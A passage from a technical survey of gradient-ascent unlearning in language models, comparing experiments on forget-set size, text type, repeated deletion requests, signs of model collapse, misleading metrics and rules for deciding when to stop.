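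Dou and colleagues saw models collapse under gradient ascent with adapters, even though adapters can change the network in fewer ways than full fine-tuning can. The product $BA$ still acts on every prompt, including those unrelated to the forget set. The clear advantage of adapters is that deleting one restores the original model exactly.

### How much text at once

Jang and colleagues tried forget sets of 1, 4, 8, 32 and 128 passages. The table gives the average accuracy on the nine tests across the five runs at each size.

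| Passages forgotten at once | 125M weights | 1.3B weights | 2.7B weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.4 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| 32 | 39.9 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| 128 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 |

On average, the two larger models barely changed with up to 32 passages, while the smallest lost about four points with only four passages. All three performed worse with 128. The five runs of the largest model at 128 ended between 34.8 and 50.2 percent, so the harm ranged from mild to near-total loss depending on the choice of passages. In the worst run, accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 62.2 to 0.4 percent.

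Unlearning also raised scores on some individual tests. The 1.3-billion-weight model's Lambada score rose from 57.4 to 67.5 percent after it forgot one set of 32 passages, but fell to 50.9 percent after it forgot another set. One run on one forget set is therefore weak evidence of how well a setting works.

Jang and colleagues got a much better result for 128 passages by dividing them into four chunks of 32 and moving to the next chunk only after the model had forgotten the current one. Average accuracy hardly fell. The model did not recover the earlier chunks, and the later ones took only one or two epochs each. The researchers suspect that the passages resemble one another, so forgetting some makes the rest easier to forget.

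Chunking differs from training with a small batch, which cycles through the whole forget set. A chunked run uses all 32 passages of a chunk in every step and moves to the next chunk as soon as the model has forgotten the current one.

The largest model needed only 8 to 10 steps for 128 passages, compared with 10 or 11 for 32, so the number of steps does not explain why unlearning 128 at once is worse. One possible reason, which these experiments do not test, is that averaging over many different passages cancels the details specific to each one and leaves what they share, which is ordinary English. A large and varied batch may therefore mainly train the model against ordinary English.

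*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also found limited harm with a small forget set, the version of TOFU that removes two authors, or 40 question-answer pairs. Gradient ascent lowered the model utility of Llama-2-7B only from 0.624 to 0.599, but the model did not forget enough: its forget quality was 0.007, below the required 0.05. On OPT-2.7B, forget quality just passed at 0.054, and utility fell from 0.511 to 0.485. The overlap between that model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set dropped much further, from 0.88 to 0.64.

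These mild results do not carry over to TOFU's larger forget set. With the batch size and number of epochs that Zhang and colleagues used, 40 pairs give about 12 steps and 400 pairs give 125, so the larger set also means ten times as many steps unless the experimenter changes one of those settings.

### The kind of text

Some text is safer to unlearn than other text. Jang and colleagues took eight passages from each of eight parts of the Pile and ran ten epochs of gradient ascent on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with five random samples per part. Extraction likelihood measures how much of a passage the model can still reproduce. The model continues the passage from a given opening, and the score is the share of ten-token sequences in its output that also occur in the true text, averaged over all possible openings.

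| Source of the passages | Change in average accuracy (points) | Extraction likelihood before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | −0.4 | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Software licences | −1.0 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Program code | −1.1 | 63.9 | 0.6 |
| Court opinions | −1.1 | 60.4 | 12.1 |
| Books | −1.9 | 70.2 | 0.0 |
| Web pages | −2.0 | 67.8 | 0.0 |
| Biomedical papers | −2.8 | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| Patent backgrounds | −4.5 | 59.4 | 0.0 |

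They observed that unlearning text with a fixed pattern, such as code or lists of email addresses, harmed the model less than unlearning English prose. This fits the idea that damage spreads through the ordinary language in the forget set, since a list of addresses contains little of it.

The ranking is rough. Every run lasted ten epochs, so a text that the model forgot after six went through four more epochs of unnecessary ascent, while the court opinions probably did little harm partly because the model had not finished forgetting them. Results also varied a lot within one source. The five runs on books ended between 46.0 and 49.9 percent, a wider gap than that between the averages for emails and web pages. A forget set of plain prose still probably needs more caution than one of phone numbers.

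### Repeated requests

Requests to delete data arrive over time, so a model's owner may need to run ascent on it many times. Two studies found that this is unsafe, although the earlier chunking result suggests that it is safe.

Dou and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for one epoch on ten public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. They then removed one book per request using adapters, with a batch size of two and a single pass over each book. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ at first and $10^{-6}$ later. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 0.25, and MT-Bench, in which another model grades conversation out of ten.

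| Books removed by ascent | Llama: MMLU | Llama: MT-Bench | Mistral: MMLU | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 8.2 | 0.61 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.60 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8.2 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 7.8 | 0.61 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 7.4 | not run | not run |

The Llama model declined in stages, and after ten books it scored worse than guessing on the exam. Mistral kept its exam score for three requests and then scored zero on everything. When the learning rate was lowered tenfold, Mistral failed on the first request, and Llama held steady for one request after the change but then continued to decline.

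Llama forgot very little. The overlap between its continuations and the true text of the first book fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. Before unlearning, the overlap for books outside the forget set was 0.23, so the model had hardly memorized that book. Gradient ascent on text that a model barely knows causes large updates from the first step, and these mostly affect its general language ability because there is little specific memory to remove.

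Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, give a theoretical reason why damage builds up over successive unlearning requests. Ascent approximately reverses the training step on the unwanted passage but ignores the passage's influence on later steps. The resulting errors accumulate with each request.

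The argument explains why errors can add up, but not how large they will become. In the chunking experiment, the errors from four rounds of ascent added up to almost nothing. Lee and colleagues drew sets of 32 passages from the same challenge and found that plain ascent cut the average accuracy of OPT-2.7B on the same nine tests from 53.8 to 37.0 percent. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights had lost less than half a point with 32 passages.

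The models probably account for part of this gap. OPT's developers removed duplicates from their training text, so OPT had memorized the passages less firmly. Before unlearning, it predicted 70 percent of their tokens correctly, compared with 93 percent for GPT-Neo. The situation with the books was similar but more extreme. Lee and colleagues also used different stopping thresholds, which makes the two results hard to compare exactly.

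The copyright study differs from the chunking experiment in nearly every setting:

| | Jang and colleagues, chunked run | Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text per request | 32 passages, 6,400 tokens | one whole book |
| Memorization beforehand | strong, by selection | weak |
| Batch | all 32 passages | 2 chunks |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$, later $10^{-6}$ |
| End of a request | when the model has forgotten the text | after one pass over the book |

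The last row is probably the most important. In the chunked run, a request got only one step when one was enough. A 100,000-token book makes 500 chunks, which at a batch size of two can mean 250 steps, even if the model has nothing left to forget. Nobody varied these settings one at a time across the two designs, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

### A starting configuration

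The following settings are a reasonable starting point for plain ascent on a model of seven or eight billion weights. They are a judgement based on the experiments above, which mostly used smaller models.

| Setting | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the loss | Answers only, or every token of a passage without a question | Avoids pushing down the wording of questions |
| Amount of text | Up to 32 passages of about 200 tokens, with larger sets in chunks | Harm rose sharply between 32 and 128 |
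| Batch | The whole chunk, with gradient accumulation if necessary | Fewer steps and a steadier direction |
| Optimizer | AdamW at a constant rate, restarted for each chunk | Old running averages would keep pushing against the previous chunk |
| Dropout and weight decay | Zero | Neither helps the model forget |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$, then $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Large models forget in fewer steps, so smaller steps give more control |
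| Weights | All of them if memory allows, otherwise adapters with their own sweep | Rates for one do not transfer to the other |

The sweep should allow more steps at lower rates. Under Adam, a rate five times lower needs roughly five times as many steps to move the weights equally far, so if 15 steps are enough at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a run at $10^{-5}$ should have about 75. The experimenter can then compare the rates once each has produced the same amount of forgetting, and choose the one that did the least harm elsewhere. Runs this short make it practical to test general ability after every step or every few steps.

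Each learning rate needs testing on at least three different forget sets, because the results of Jang and colleagues varied widely with the choice of passages. Measuring beforehand how much of the text the model can reproduce is also useful. If it reproduces the text no better than comparable text it has never seen, ascent has little to remove and will mostly damage the model.

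## Recognising collapse in outputs and scores

A model in catastrophic collapse writes text that any reader can recognise as broken. Unlearning scores are less dependable, because several of them improve as the text gets worse.

### What a collapsing model writes

Yao and colleagues printed many of their models' answers, which makes the symptoms of collapse easy to see. They ran plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, using harmful questions and answers from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset as the forget set. Their ordinary prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

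After about 200 batches, the model still wrote harmful and insulting answers. When asked whether thin or fat people look better, it wrote that this "depends on the person thh and how attractive someone is". Apart from the broken word "thh", the answer reads like internet forum chatter. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered the same question with only whitespace.

In a run of about 1,000 batches, labelled a failed case, the model answered one harmful question with "httpsbleacherbleacherin" and the question about thin and fat people with part of a sentence followed by single letters on separate lines. Its answers to ordinary prompts were also damaged. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer:" five times. Its reply to a question about obesity was grammatical but put China's population at over 2,000 million.

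In other runs, the output ended with a single character repeated, or with the fragment "texttt" (part of a typesetting command) repeated without spaces. These symptoms appear in no fixed order in the printed examples.

A model that produces broken text only on the forget prompts has not yet collapsed. Collapse also affects unrelated prompts, and it can begin on ones that a general test does not cover. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 forget facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. One of their methods was gradient difference (GradDiff), which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set. They then asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but the model unlearned with GradDiff rambled about which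 letters were the same.

This model's retain set covered only neighbouring topics. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 64 percent on general knowledge, and from 36 to 6 percent on questions with the same sentence pattern as the forget questions but a different subject.

### Why the forget-set loss is a poor guide

In the plain ascent run on OPT-1.3B, the forget-set loss had passed 60 by about the 200th batch, but the model was still giving harmful answers. Yao and colleagues concluded that the loss is a poor indicator of whether unlearning has worked, and they continued their runs for three to five times as many batches after it rose sharply.

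The size of the loss is hard to interpret because the plotted curve could show either a total or a per-token average. The paper's formula sums the loss over an answer's tokens. If the curve does the same, a loss of 60 on a 60-token answer is only one per token, which is unremarkable. If the curve shows an average per token, the loss is more than five times the value of about 10.8 that uniform guessing among OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens would give.

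On either reading, the loss measures the probability of one recorded answer, but a harmful question has many possible harmful answers. Suppose the recorded reply to a request for insults begins with a particular insult. Ascent can make that word practically impossible, which raises the loss without limit, but the next most likely insult gains the most probability from each step. The model can therefore reach a very high loss on the recorded answer and still write an equally harmful one.

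### Harmful answers, copied text and false answers

Yao and colleagues then tested ascent on three kinds of unwanted output, using OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. These runs included the extra loss term that protects ordinary prompts, so the results show how gibberish affects the scores when it is mostly confined to the forget topic, not how plain ascent affects a whole model.

The test for harmful answers used 200 prompts from the forget set and 200 similar prompts that the model had not unlearned. A classifier trained on the same dataset flagged the harmful replies.

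In the copyright experiment, they first trained the models on the first Harry Potter novel and then ran gradient ascent on part of it. They gave each model 200 characters from the book and compared the next 200 characters it generated with the real text. They counted an overlap above a threshold as a leak.

The forget set for false answers came from HaluEval, a collection of misleading questions with wrong answers. A reply counted as false if it was at least 10 percent more similar to the recorded wrong answer than to the correct one.

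The table gives the share of unwanted outputs on the forget set and the diversity of those outputs, measured as the proportion of distinct tokens.

| Unwanted output | Model | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Diversity before | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | OPT-1.3B | 47 | 1 | 0.787 | 0.118 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 52.5 | 1.5 | 0.823 | 0.206 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 54 | 2 | 0.355 | 0.953 |
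| Copied text | OPT-1.3B | 15 | 0 | 0.828 | 0.007 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 74 | 0 | 0.819 | 0.007 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 81 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.007 |
| False answers | OPT-1.3B | 58.5 | 11 | 0.852 | 0.015 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 60 | 10.5 | 0.846 | 0.001 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 49.5 | 13 | 0.435 | 0.035 |

A diversity of 0.007 means about one distinct token in every 140. The models were mostly repeating one character and no longer writing other stories in place of Harry Potter.

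The effect extended beyond the forget set. The share of harmful outputs on the similar prompts fell to between 1 and 4 percent, and the leak rate on passages of the novel that the models had not unlearned fell to zero. Yao and colleagues take the result on harmful prompts as evidence that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour. But the outputs are equally consistent with a model that has learned to write nothing useful whenever a prompt resembles the forget set. They explain the result on false answers in a similar way, arguing that the model only has to learn which kinds of question it should answer.

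The leak rate can also count invented text as leaked, even when the text isn't gibberish. OPT-1.3B leaked on 15 percent of prompts before unlearning, but on 78 percent after the researchers trained it further on other books. They explain that the further training made its completions longer and more related to Harry Potter, although the content was entirely invented.

### The TOFU curves

Zhang and colleagues tracked the collapse over time by running gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs. The learning rate rose to $10^{-5}$ during the first epoch and then fell steadily. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

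Under gradient ascent, model utility quickly fell to zero. Losing one ability is enough to cause this, so the curve alone does not show that the model lost them all at once. On general-knowledge questions, the model's KL divergence from the original grew explosively, and the model then produced gibberish. The divergence also grew explosively on the forget set, whereas with NPO it grew slowly and levelled off.

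When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, forget quality under gradient ascent rose until the sixth gradient step and then dropped drastically. It also peaked at the sixth step when ascent was combined with training on the retain set. With a learning rate of at most $10^{-5}$, six steps can move a weight by only about $6 \times 10^{-5}$.

The truth ratio probably explains the shape of the curve. At the start, the model gives the true answers much higher probability than the false ones, so its truth ratios are much lower than those of a reference model that was not trained on data about the authors. Ascent raises them, and for a few steps the two models' ratios overlap. But ascent also lowers the probabilities of the false answers, which share most of their wording with the true ones. Once all of these probabilities are tiny, their ratio depends on arbitrary effects of the damage,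 and the values move away from the reference model's again. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test penalises a difference in either direction.

For 5 and 10 percent of the authors, forget quality under ascent also rose and fell, but its peak stayed below the passing mark of 0.05. The number of questions accounts for part of this difference. With $n$ questions for each model, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds roughly

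$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

A model passes if it differs from the reference model by no more than 0.30 on the 40 questions about two authors, or 0.14 on the 200 questions about ten. For twenty authors, Zhang and colleagues sampled at most 300 questions, which gives a limit of 0.11. The limit is therefore almost three times as high for two authors as for twenty.

They also measured less often on the larger tasks, once per epoch instead of once per step. An epoch is about 6 steps for ten authors and 12 or 13 for twenty. Since the whole rise took only six steps on the smallest task, a brief peak on the larger ones could have fallen between two measurements.

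### Which scores gibberish passes

A score that only checks for the absence of something is easy to satisfy with an empty answer.

| Score | Result for gibberish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers | Passes | A blank contains nothing harmful |
| Leak rate and extraction likelihood | Pass | The output shares no passages with the forgotten text |
| Share of false answers | Mostly passes | The output resembles neither the wrong answer nor the correct one |
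| Accuracy on forgotten facts, multiple choice | Passes | The target is the accuracy of random guessing |
| Loss and KL divergence on the forget set | Look excellent | Both grow with the damage |
| Perplexity on unrelated text | Fails if the damage is general | The model gives real text a low probability |
| Diversity | Usually fails | The output repeats a few tokens |
| Model utility | Fails if the damage is general | One lost ability is enough |
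| Forget quality | Fails | The retrained model writes fluent guesses |
| Refusal rate | Fails | Neither a blank nor a repeated word is a refusal |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so it is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. Researchers measure a damaged model's perplexity on real text about unrelated subjects, which rises after collapse. They also use an undamaged model to score the damaged model's output, but this perplexity can stay low even when the output is gibberish, because a long repetition is easy to predict.

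Yao and colleagues used the second kind of perplexity to measure fluency, so they did not report it when more than 80 percent of an output was one repeated character. This rule did not exclude their unlearned Llama 2 model's outputs on harmful prompts, which scored 1.288 for fluency (lower is better), compared with 0.799 for the original model. These figures are probably logarithms, because a perplexity cannot be lower than one.

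The same Llama 2 model had the highest diversity in the table above, 0.953, although many of its printed answers were the run-on string "textttextttexttt". If the program counted words separated by spaces instead of tokens, it would treat such a string as a single word with no repetition. The original Llama 2 scored only 0.355 because it often repeated its own sentences. Diversity is therefore meaningful only when compared with the original model's score and read alongside the outputs.

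Damage from unlearning can also look like success on multiple-choice tests. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to questions about hazardous biology that their models were supposed to have unlearned. Models unlearned with methods of the gradient ascent family chose it far more often than the others did, which looked like ignorance. But they chose the fifth option at a similarly high rate when the researchers replaced its text with a sentence about liking the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2 percent of the time and the weather sentence 17.7 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The models had been avoiding the first four positions regardless of what the fifth contained.

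Gu and colleagues also measured the entropy of the answer's first token, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely over the vocabulary. For example, the entropy is 0.69 when two tokens split the probability evenly and 0.06 when one of them has 99 percent of it. The entropy fell sharply after gradient ascent, as expected from the update.

A general exam such as MMLU can miss gibberish that stays within the forget topic. Peleg and colleagues had models forget four real topics one after another and counted how many answers to the forget questions were gibberish. For Llama 3.2 with GradDiff, the share rose from 0.4 to 84.1 percent, while MMLU accuracy only fell from 58.0 to 57.2 percent. For a three-billion-weight Ministral model, gibberish reached 94.1 percent and MMLU accuracy rose slightly. But accuracy dropped sharply on questions close to the forget topics, such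 as other facts about the same people or spacecraft, from 44.0 to 17.3 percent for Llama and from 38.7 to 12.0 percent for Ministral.

### Is gibberish an acceptable result?

Yao and colleagues argue that gibberish is an acceptable response to the forget prompts. They assume a developer who has only examples of bad answers and cannot afford to pay people to write good ones. Such a developer can teach the model what to avoid but not what to write instead, so a blank or an unrelated string is the best available result. They add that one harmful reply can destroy a user's trust, even after many good ones, and that no answer is better than a wrong one. A program could also detect nonsense and replace it with a stock refusal.

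They support this by comparing ascent on OPT-1.3B with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of good and bad answers. After ascent, 1 percent of replies to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 4 percent after human feedback. Ascent also took only about 2 percent as much computing time. But the diversity of the replies was 0.118 after ascent and 0.868 after human feedback.

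Zhang and colleagues accept this reasoning only in part. They write that gibberish may be tolerable if the aim is only to prevent unwanted output, but not if the aim is a model that behaves like one retrained without the data. A retrained model would guess fluently, and their best method did roughly that, giving answers in the usual form but with the wrong facts.

This ideal conflicts with that of Gu and colleagues, who want an unlearned model to say that it does not know, and to say so again when asked again. They think made-up answers mislead users more than open uncertainty does. A model that always refused would meet their standard on the forget set but could fail a comparison with a retrained model, which would guess. No single output satisfies all three positions, so whether gibberish is acceptable depends on the aim of the unlearning.

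The case for tolerating gibberish also depends on it being harmless, and the results of Peleg and colleagues cast doubt on this. The objective does not control what the model writes instead of the forgotten answer. Asked about a pop star's public crisis, the model unlearned with GradDiff invented allegations of sexual abuse. Peleg and colleagues call such output unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds. A high rate of gibberish also did not guarantee forgetting. In the Llama 3.2 run with 84.1 percent gibberish, the model still revealed 38 percent of the facts it was meant to forget in response to at least one phrasing of the question.

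A filter for nonsense would catch blank outputs but not a fluent accusation, so the defence is strongest when the output is blank and limited to the forget topic. When gibberish spreads to ordinary prompts, both sides count the run as a failure. Yao and colleagues say their own failed case destroyed the model's usefulness.

### Checks to run during training

A few measurements, taken before the run and then every few steps, cover the symptoms above. This selection is a judgement based on these experiments.

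1. **Sample answers.** Generate replies to about 20 fixed prompts, half from the forget set and half unrelated, and read them. The unrelated prompts should have the same format as the forget set. Yao and colleagues found that a model can learn to decide what to write from the format alone, so fluent book text may coexist with nonsense on every question.
2. **Loss on unrelated text.** Use the same few passages each time and compare the loss with its starting value. Uniform guessing among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give about 10.4 per token, but a model becomes useless long before that.
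3. **KL divergence from the original model on ordinary questions.** In the TOFU runs it grew quickly before the model began to write gibberish, so it can serve as an early warning.
4. **Diversity and blank answers.** Count distinct tokens, not words, and record the share of replies that are empty. Compare both with the original model's figures.
5. **Entropy of the first token on ordinary questions.** A sharp fall from the original model's value suggests that a few tokens are taking over.
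6. **Near misses.** Include questions that use a word from the forget set in another sense, and questions that share its sentence patterns but have a different subject.

The interval between checks should be a number of steps, not epochs, because a model can break down within one epoch.

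## Deciding when to stop

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, so the experimenter has to choose when to end the run. If it ends too early, a user can still extract the text that was meant to be forgotten, and a few steps too many can ruin the model. There are five main stopping rules.

| Stop when | What the rule needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The run has taken a fixed number of steps | A count from earlier runs | The right count changes with the text and the model |
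| The model predicts the forget text no better than unseen text | Comparable text that the model has never seen | A ruined model also passes |
| The forget-set loss reaches a ceiling | Only the training log | The loss is a poor guide to what the model writes |
| General ability falls to a floor | A test unrelated to the forget set | Some tests miss the damage, and the damage may come before the forgetting |
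| Forget quality peaks | A retrained model | Practitioners do not have one |

### A fixed number of steps

Copying a step count from an earlier run is the simplest way to decide when to stop, but it is unreliable because the number of steps needed varies. When Jang and colleagues made the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model forget a single passage, five runs with different passages took 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 steps to reach the same target. Sets of 32 passages took 13 to 15 steps, and sets of 128 took 6 to 9. Using the 32-passage count for 128 passages would have meant about twice as many steps as necessary.

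In one paper's comparison of text types, every run lasted ten steps. For court opinions, the five runs ended with extraction likelihoods of 2.4, 4.8, 13.8, 15.2 and 24.1 percent. The paper's limit for forgotten text was 5.68 percent, so three runs stopped too early.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem on TOFU. They write that gradient ascent often requires early stopping, but that the right time to stop depends on the case and "does not follow a discernible pattern". Some of the variation probably comes from how strongly the model has memorized the text.

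If the checkpoints are far apart, a run can pass over the useful range between them. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (May 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to memorize profiles of 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive planted phrase. They then unlearned the profiles and tested recall by giving the model the first six words of a phrase and checking whether it completed the phrase. They compared runs at $K$ = 100, 400, 800 and 1,600, where $K$ is probably the number of steps, though the paper does not define it.

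With gradient ascent, the model still recalled about 87 percent of the phrases at $K = 100$. At $K = 400$ and above, it recalled none and failed all 360 probes, which seem to be the 60 phrases and five ordinary questions about each author. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. The probes can't confirm that, because they all concern authors the model was supposed to forget, so thorough forgetting would also score zero. But broad damage is the likelier explanation, because the phrases also vanished from the written reasoning, even though the unlearning loss covered only the answers. Li and colleagues tested no values of $K$ between 100 and 400, where any usable checkpoint would lie.

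### A target taken from unseen text

Jang and colleagues ended their main runs with a rule based on two measures of how well the model remembers a passage. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. For a passage $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\right],$$

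where the bracket counts one if the model's most probable token is the correct one and zero otherwise.

Extraction likelihood, the measure from the comparison of text types, imitates an attacker who types the opening of a passage and lets the model continue, always with its most probable token. It averages the overlap with the true text over openings of every length:

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n} \sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{overlap}_n\!\left(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\right).$$

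Here $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation and $x_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the passage. The overlap is the share of $n$-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the passage, and Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10. If 50 tokens remain and the model copies only the first 14, its 50-token continuation contains 41 ten-token sequences, of which five match, so the overlap is 5/41, or about 12 percent.

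A passage counts as forgotten when both measures are at or below their averages on a collection $D'$ of unseen text:

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{EL}_n(x') \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MA}(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{MA}(x').$$

For $D'$, Jang and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, in the same mix of sources as the training data, from the validation part of the Pile, which the models had not seen in training. On these passages, the 1.3-billion-weight model had an average extraction likelihood of 5.68 percent and a memorization accuracy of 33.27 percent. The target for memorization accuracy cannot be zero because the model predicts a third of the tokens in unfamiliar text from its general language ability, and ascent that pushes accuracy far below this level is probably removing some of that ability.

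On the forget sets of 32 passages, the same model started with an extraction likelihood of 67.6 percent and a memorization accuracy of 92.2 percent. It predicted about 183 of 199 tokens correctly in a typical 200-token passage, and that number had to fall to about 66 to meet the target. The runs met the target after 13.8 steps on average, when extraction likelihood was 1.9 percent and memorization accuracy was 30.4 percent.

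Extraction likelihood had already fallen to a third of its limit when memorization accuracy only just met its own. Memorization accuracy usually determines when a run stops, which probably explains why the choice of $n$ hardly mattered. With $n$ set to 5, 10, 20 or 40, the limit on extraction likelihood ranged from 7.85 to 2.66 percent, but the model's average accuracy on the nine general tests after unlearning stayed between 49.85 and 49.93 percent.

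Memorization accuracy also takes much less compute. It needs one pass over each passage, whereas extraction likelihood needs 190 continuations of a 200-token passage, or up to about 640,000 generated tokens for a set of 32 passages. A program can check memorization accuracy after every step and compute extraction likelihood only once memorization accuracy reaches its limit.

### What it costs to reach the target

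Jang and colleagues also tried a weaker stopping point, ending ascent as soon as GPT-Neo was safer from extraction than the OPT model of the same size. The table compares both stopping points with the original model for 32 passages, averaged over five runs. The dialogue score measures how closely the model's replies match reference replies in four conversation datasets.

| Weights | Stopping point | Steps | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorization accuracy (%) | Accuracy on nine tests (%) | Dialogue score | Perplexity on the Pile | Perplexity on Wikitext |
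|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | Original | – | 30.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 | 17.8 | 38.3 |
| | Safer than OPT | 11.0 | 3.7 | 50.1 | 42.6 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 75.2 |
| | Unseen-text target | 17.2 | 1.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 2.6 | 577.6 | 1,986.1 |
| 1.3B | Original | – | 67.6 | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 18.6 |
| | Safer than OPT | 8.0 | 11.0 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 20.3 |
| | Unseen-text target | 13.8 | 1.9 | 30.4 | 49.7 | 8.5 | 15.8 | 26.8 |
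| 2.7B | Original | – | 70.4 | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 16.2 |
| | Safer than OPT | 5.4 | 13.0 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| | Unseen-text target | 10.8 | 1.6 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 | 17.9 | 21.1 |

For the 1.3-billion-weight model, accuracy on the nine tests barely changed, from 49.8 to 49.7 percent, but the dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5. That entire drop came in the last six steps or so, between the weaker stopping point and the full target. The smallest model's dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 2.6, and its perplexity on the Pile rose from 17.8 to 578, equivalent to a rise in average loss per token from 2.9 to 6.4. Most of the increase also came in the last six steps. Only the largest model reached the target with its dialogue score almost intact.

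Jang and colleagues suggest that perplexity rises because ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary without changing which token is most likely. This could explain why the larger models kept their accuracy, but not why the smallest model's replies broke down. It also fits poorly with the ascent update, which tends to raise the probability of the most likely wrong token.

The printed samples from the 1.3-billion-parameter model show how it continues forgotten text once unlearning reaches the target. Given the first 100 tokens of an illustrator's blog page, the original model recited the rest. After unlearning, it wrote that it had been working on a computer graphics project "for a while now" and repeated this until the end. Given the opening of another blogger's biography, it continued with the recent singles of an unnamed British singer. The repetition in the first answer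 already looks like the start of collapse, while the second answer is what one would hope for from a model that had never seen the page.

### Where the target misleads

Jang and colleagues compare the target with the average over the whole forget set, so the set can pass while one passage is still memorized. If 31 passages each have a memorization accuracy of 28 percent and the last has 100 percent, the average is 30.25 percent, which meets the target. Extraction likelihood can pass in the same way, with 31 passages at 1 percent and one at 100.

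Extraction likelihood also misses short secrets. With $n = 10$, a continuation that copies nine tokens and then diverges has an overlap of zero, although nine tokens can hold a name or a short phone number. A smaller $n$ would detect more of these secrets.

The stopping target depends on which unseen text is used, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Their unseen text mixes every kind of text in the Pile, while a forget set may contain only one kind. A standard software licence appears in thousands of files, so a model that never saw one particular copy would still predict most of its words. Lowering the model's accuracy on that licence to the average for mixed text would make it worse at licences than a model retrained without that copy. Unseen text of the same kind as the forget set gives a fairer target.

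Both conditions only set upper limits, so a model that falls far below them also passes. One step can take a model that far. In one run, the largest GPT-Neo model forgot a single passage and stopped with a memorization accuracy of 3.0 percent, against a target of 34.02, though its general ability hardly changed. Its worst run on 128 passages ended at 16.5 percent, and the model lost most of its general ability. Another run on 128 passages ended close to the target, at 31.1 percent, but still lowered accuracy on the nine tests from 52.3 to 38.7 percent.

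Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark in which models forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, offer another way to compare forget text with unseen text. They use a membership inference attack, which guesses from the model's loss whether a passage was in the training data. If the loss on the forget text stays too low, the attacker can tell that the model trained on it, and if the loss is abnormally high, the attacker can tell that someone removed it. Their measure of privacy leakage is

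$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}},$$

where, under their sign convention, AUC is the probability that a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. Too little unlearning gives a large negative value and too much gives a large positive one.

The formula needs a retrained model, but Shi and colleagues note that the retrained model's AUC is generally about 0.5, unless the forget text and the unseen text differ in kind. A practitioner with unseen text from the same source could therefore stop when the unlearned model's AUC reaches 0.5. Because the AUC can miss this target in either direction, the practitioner can also use it to detect a run that has gone too far.

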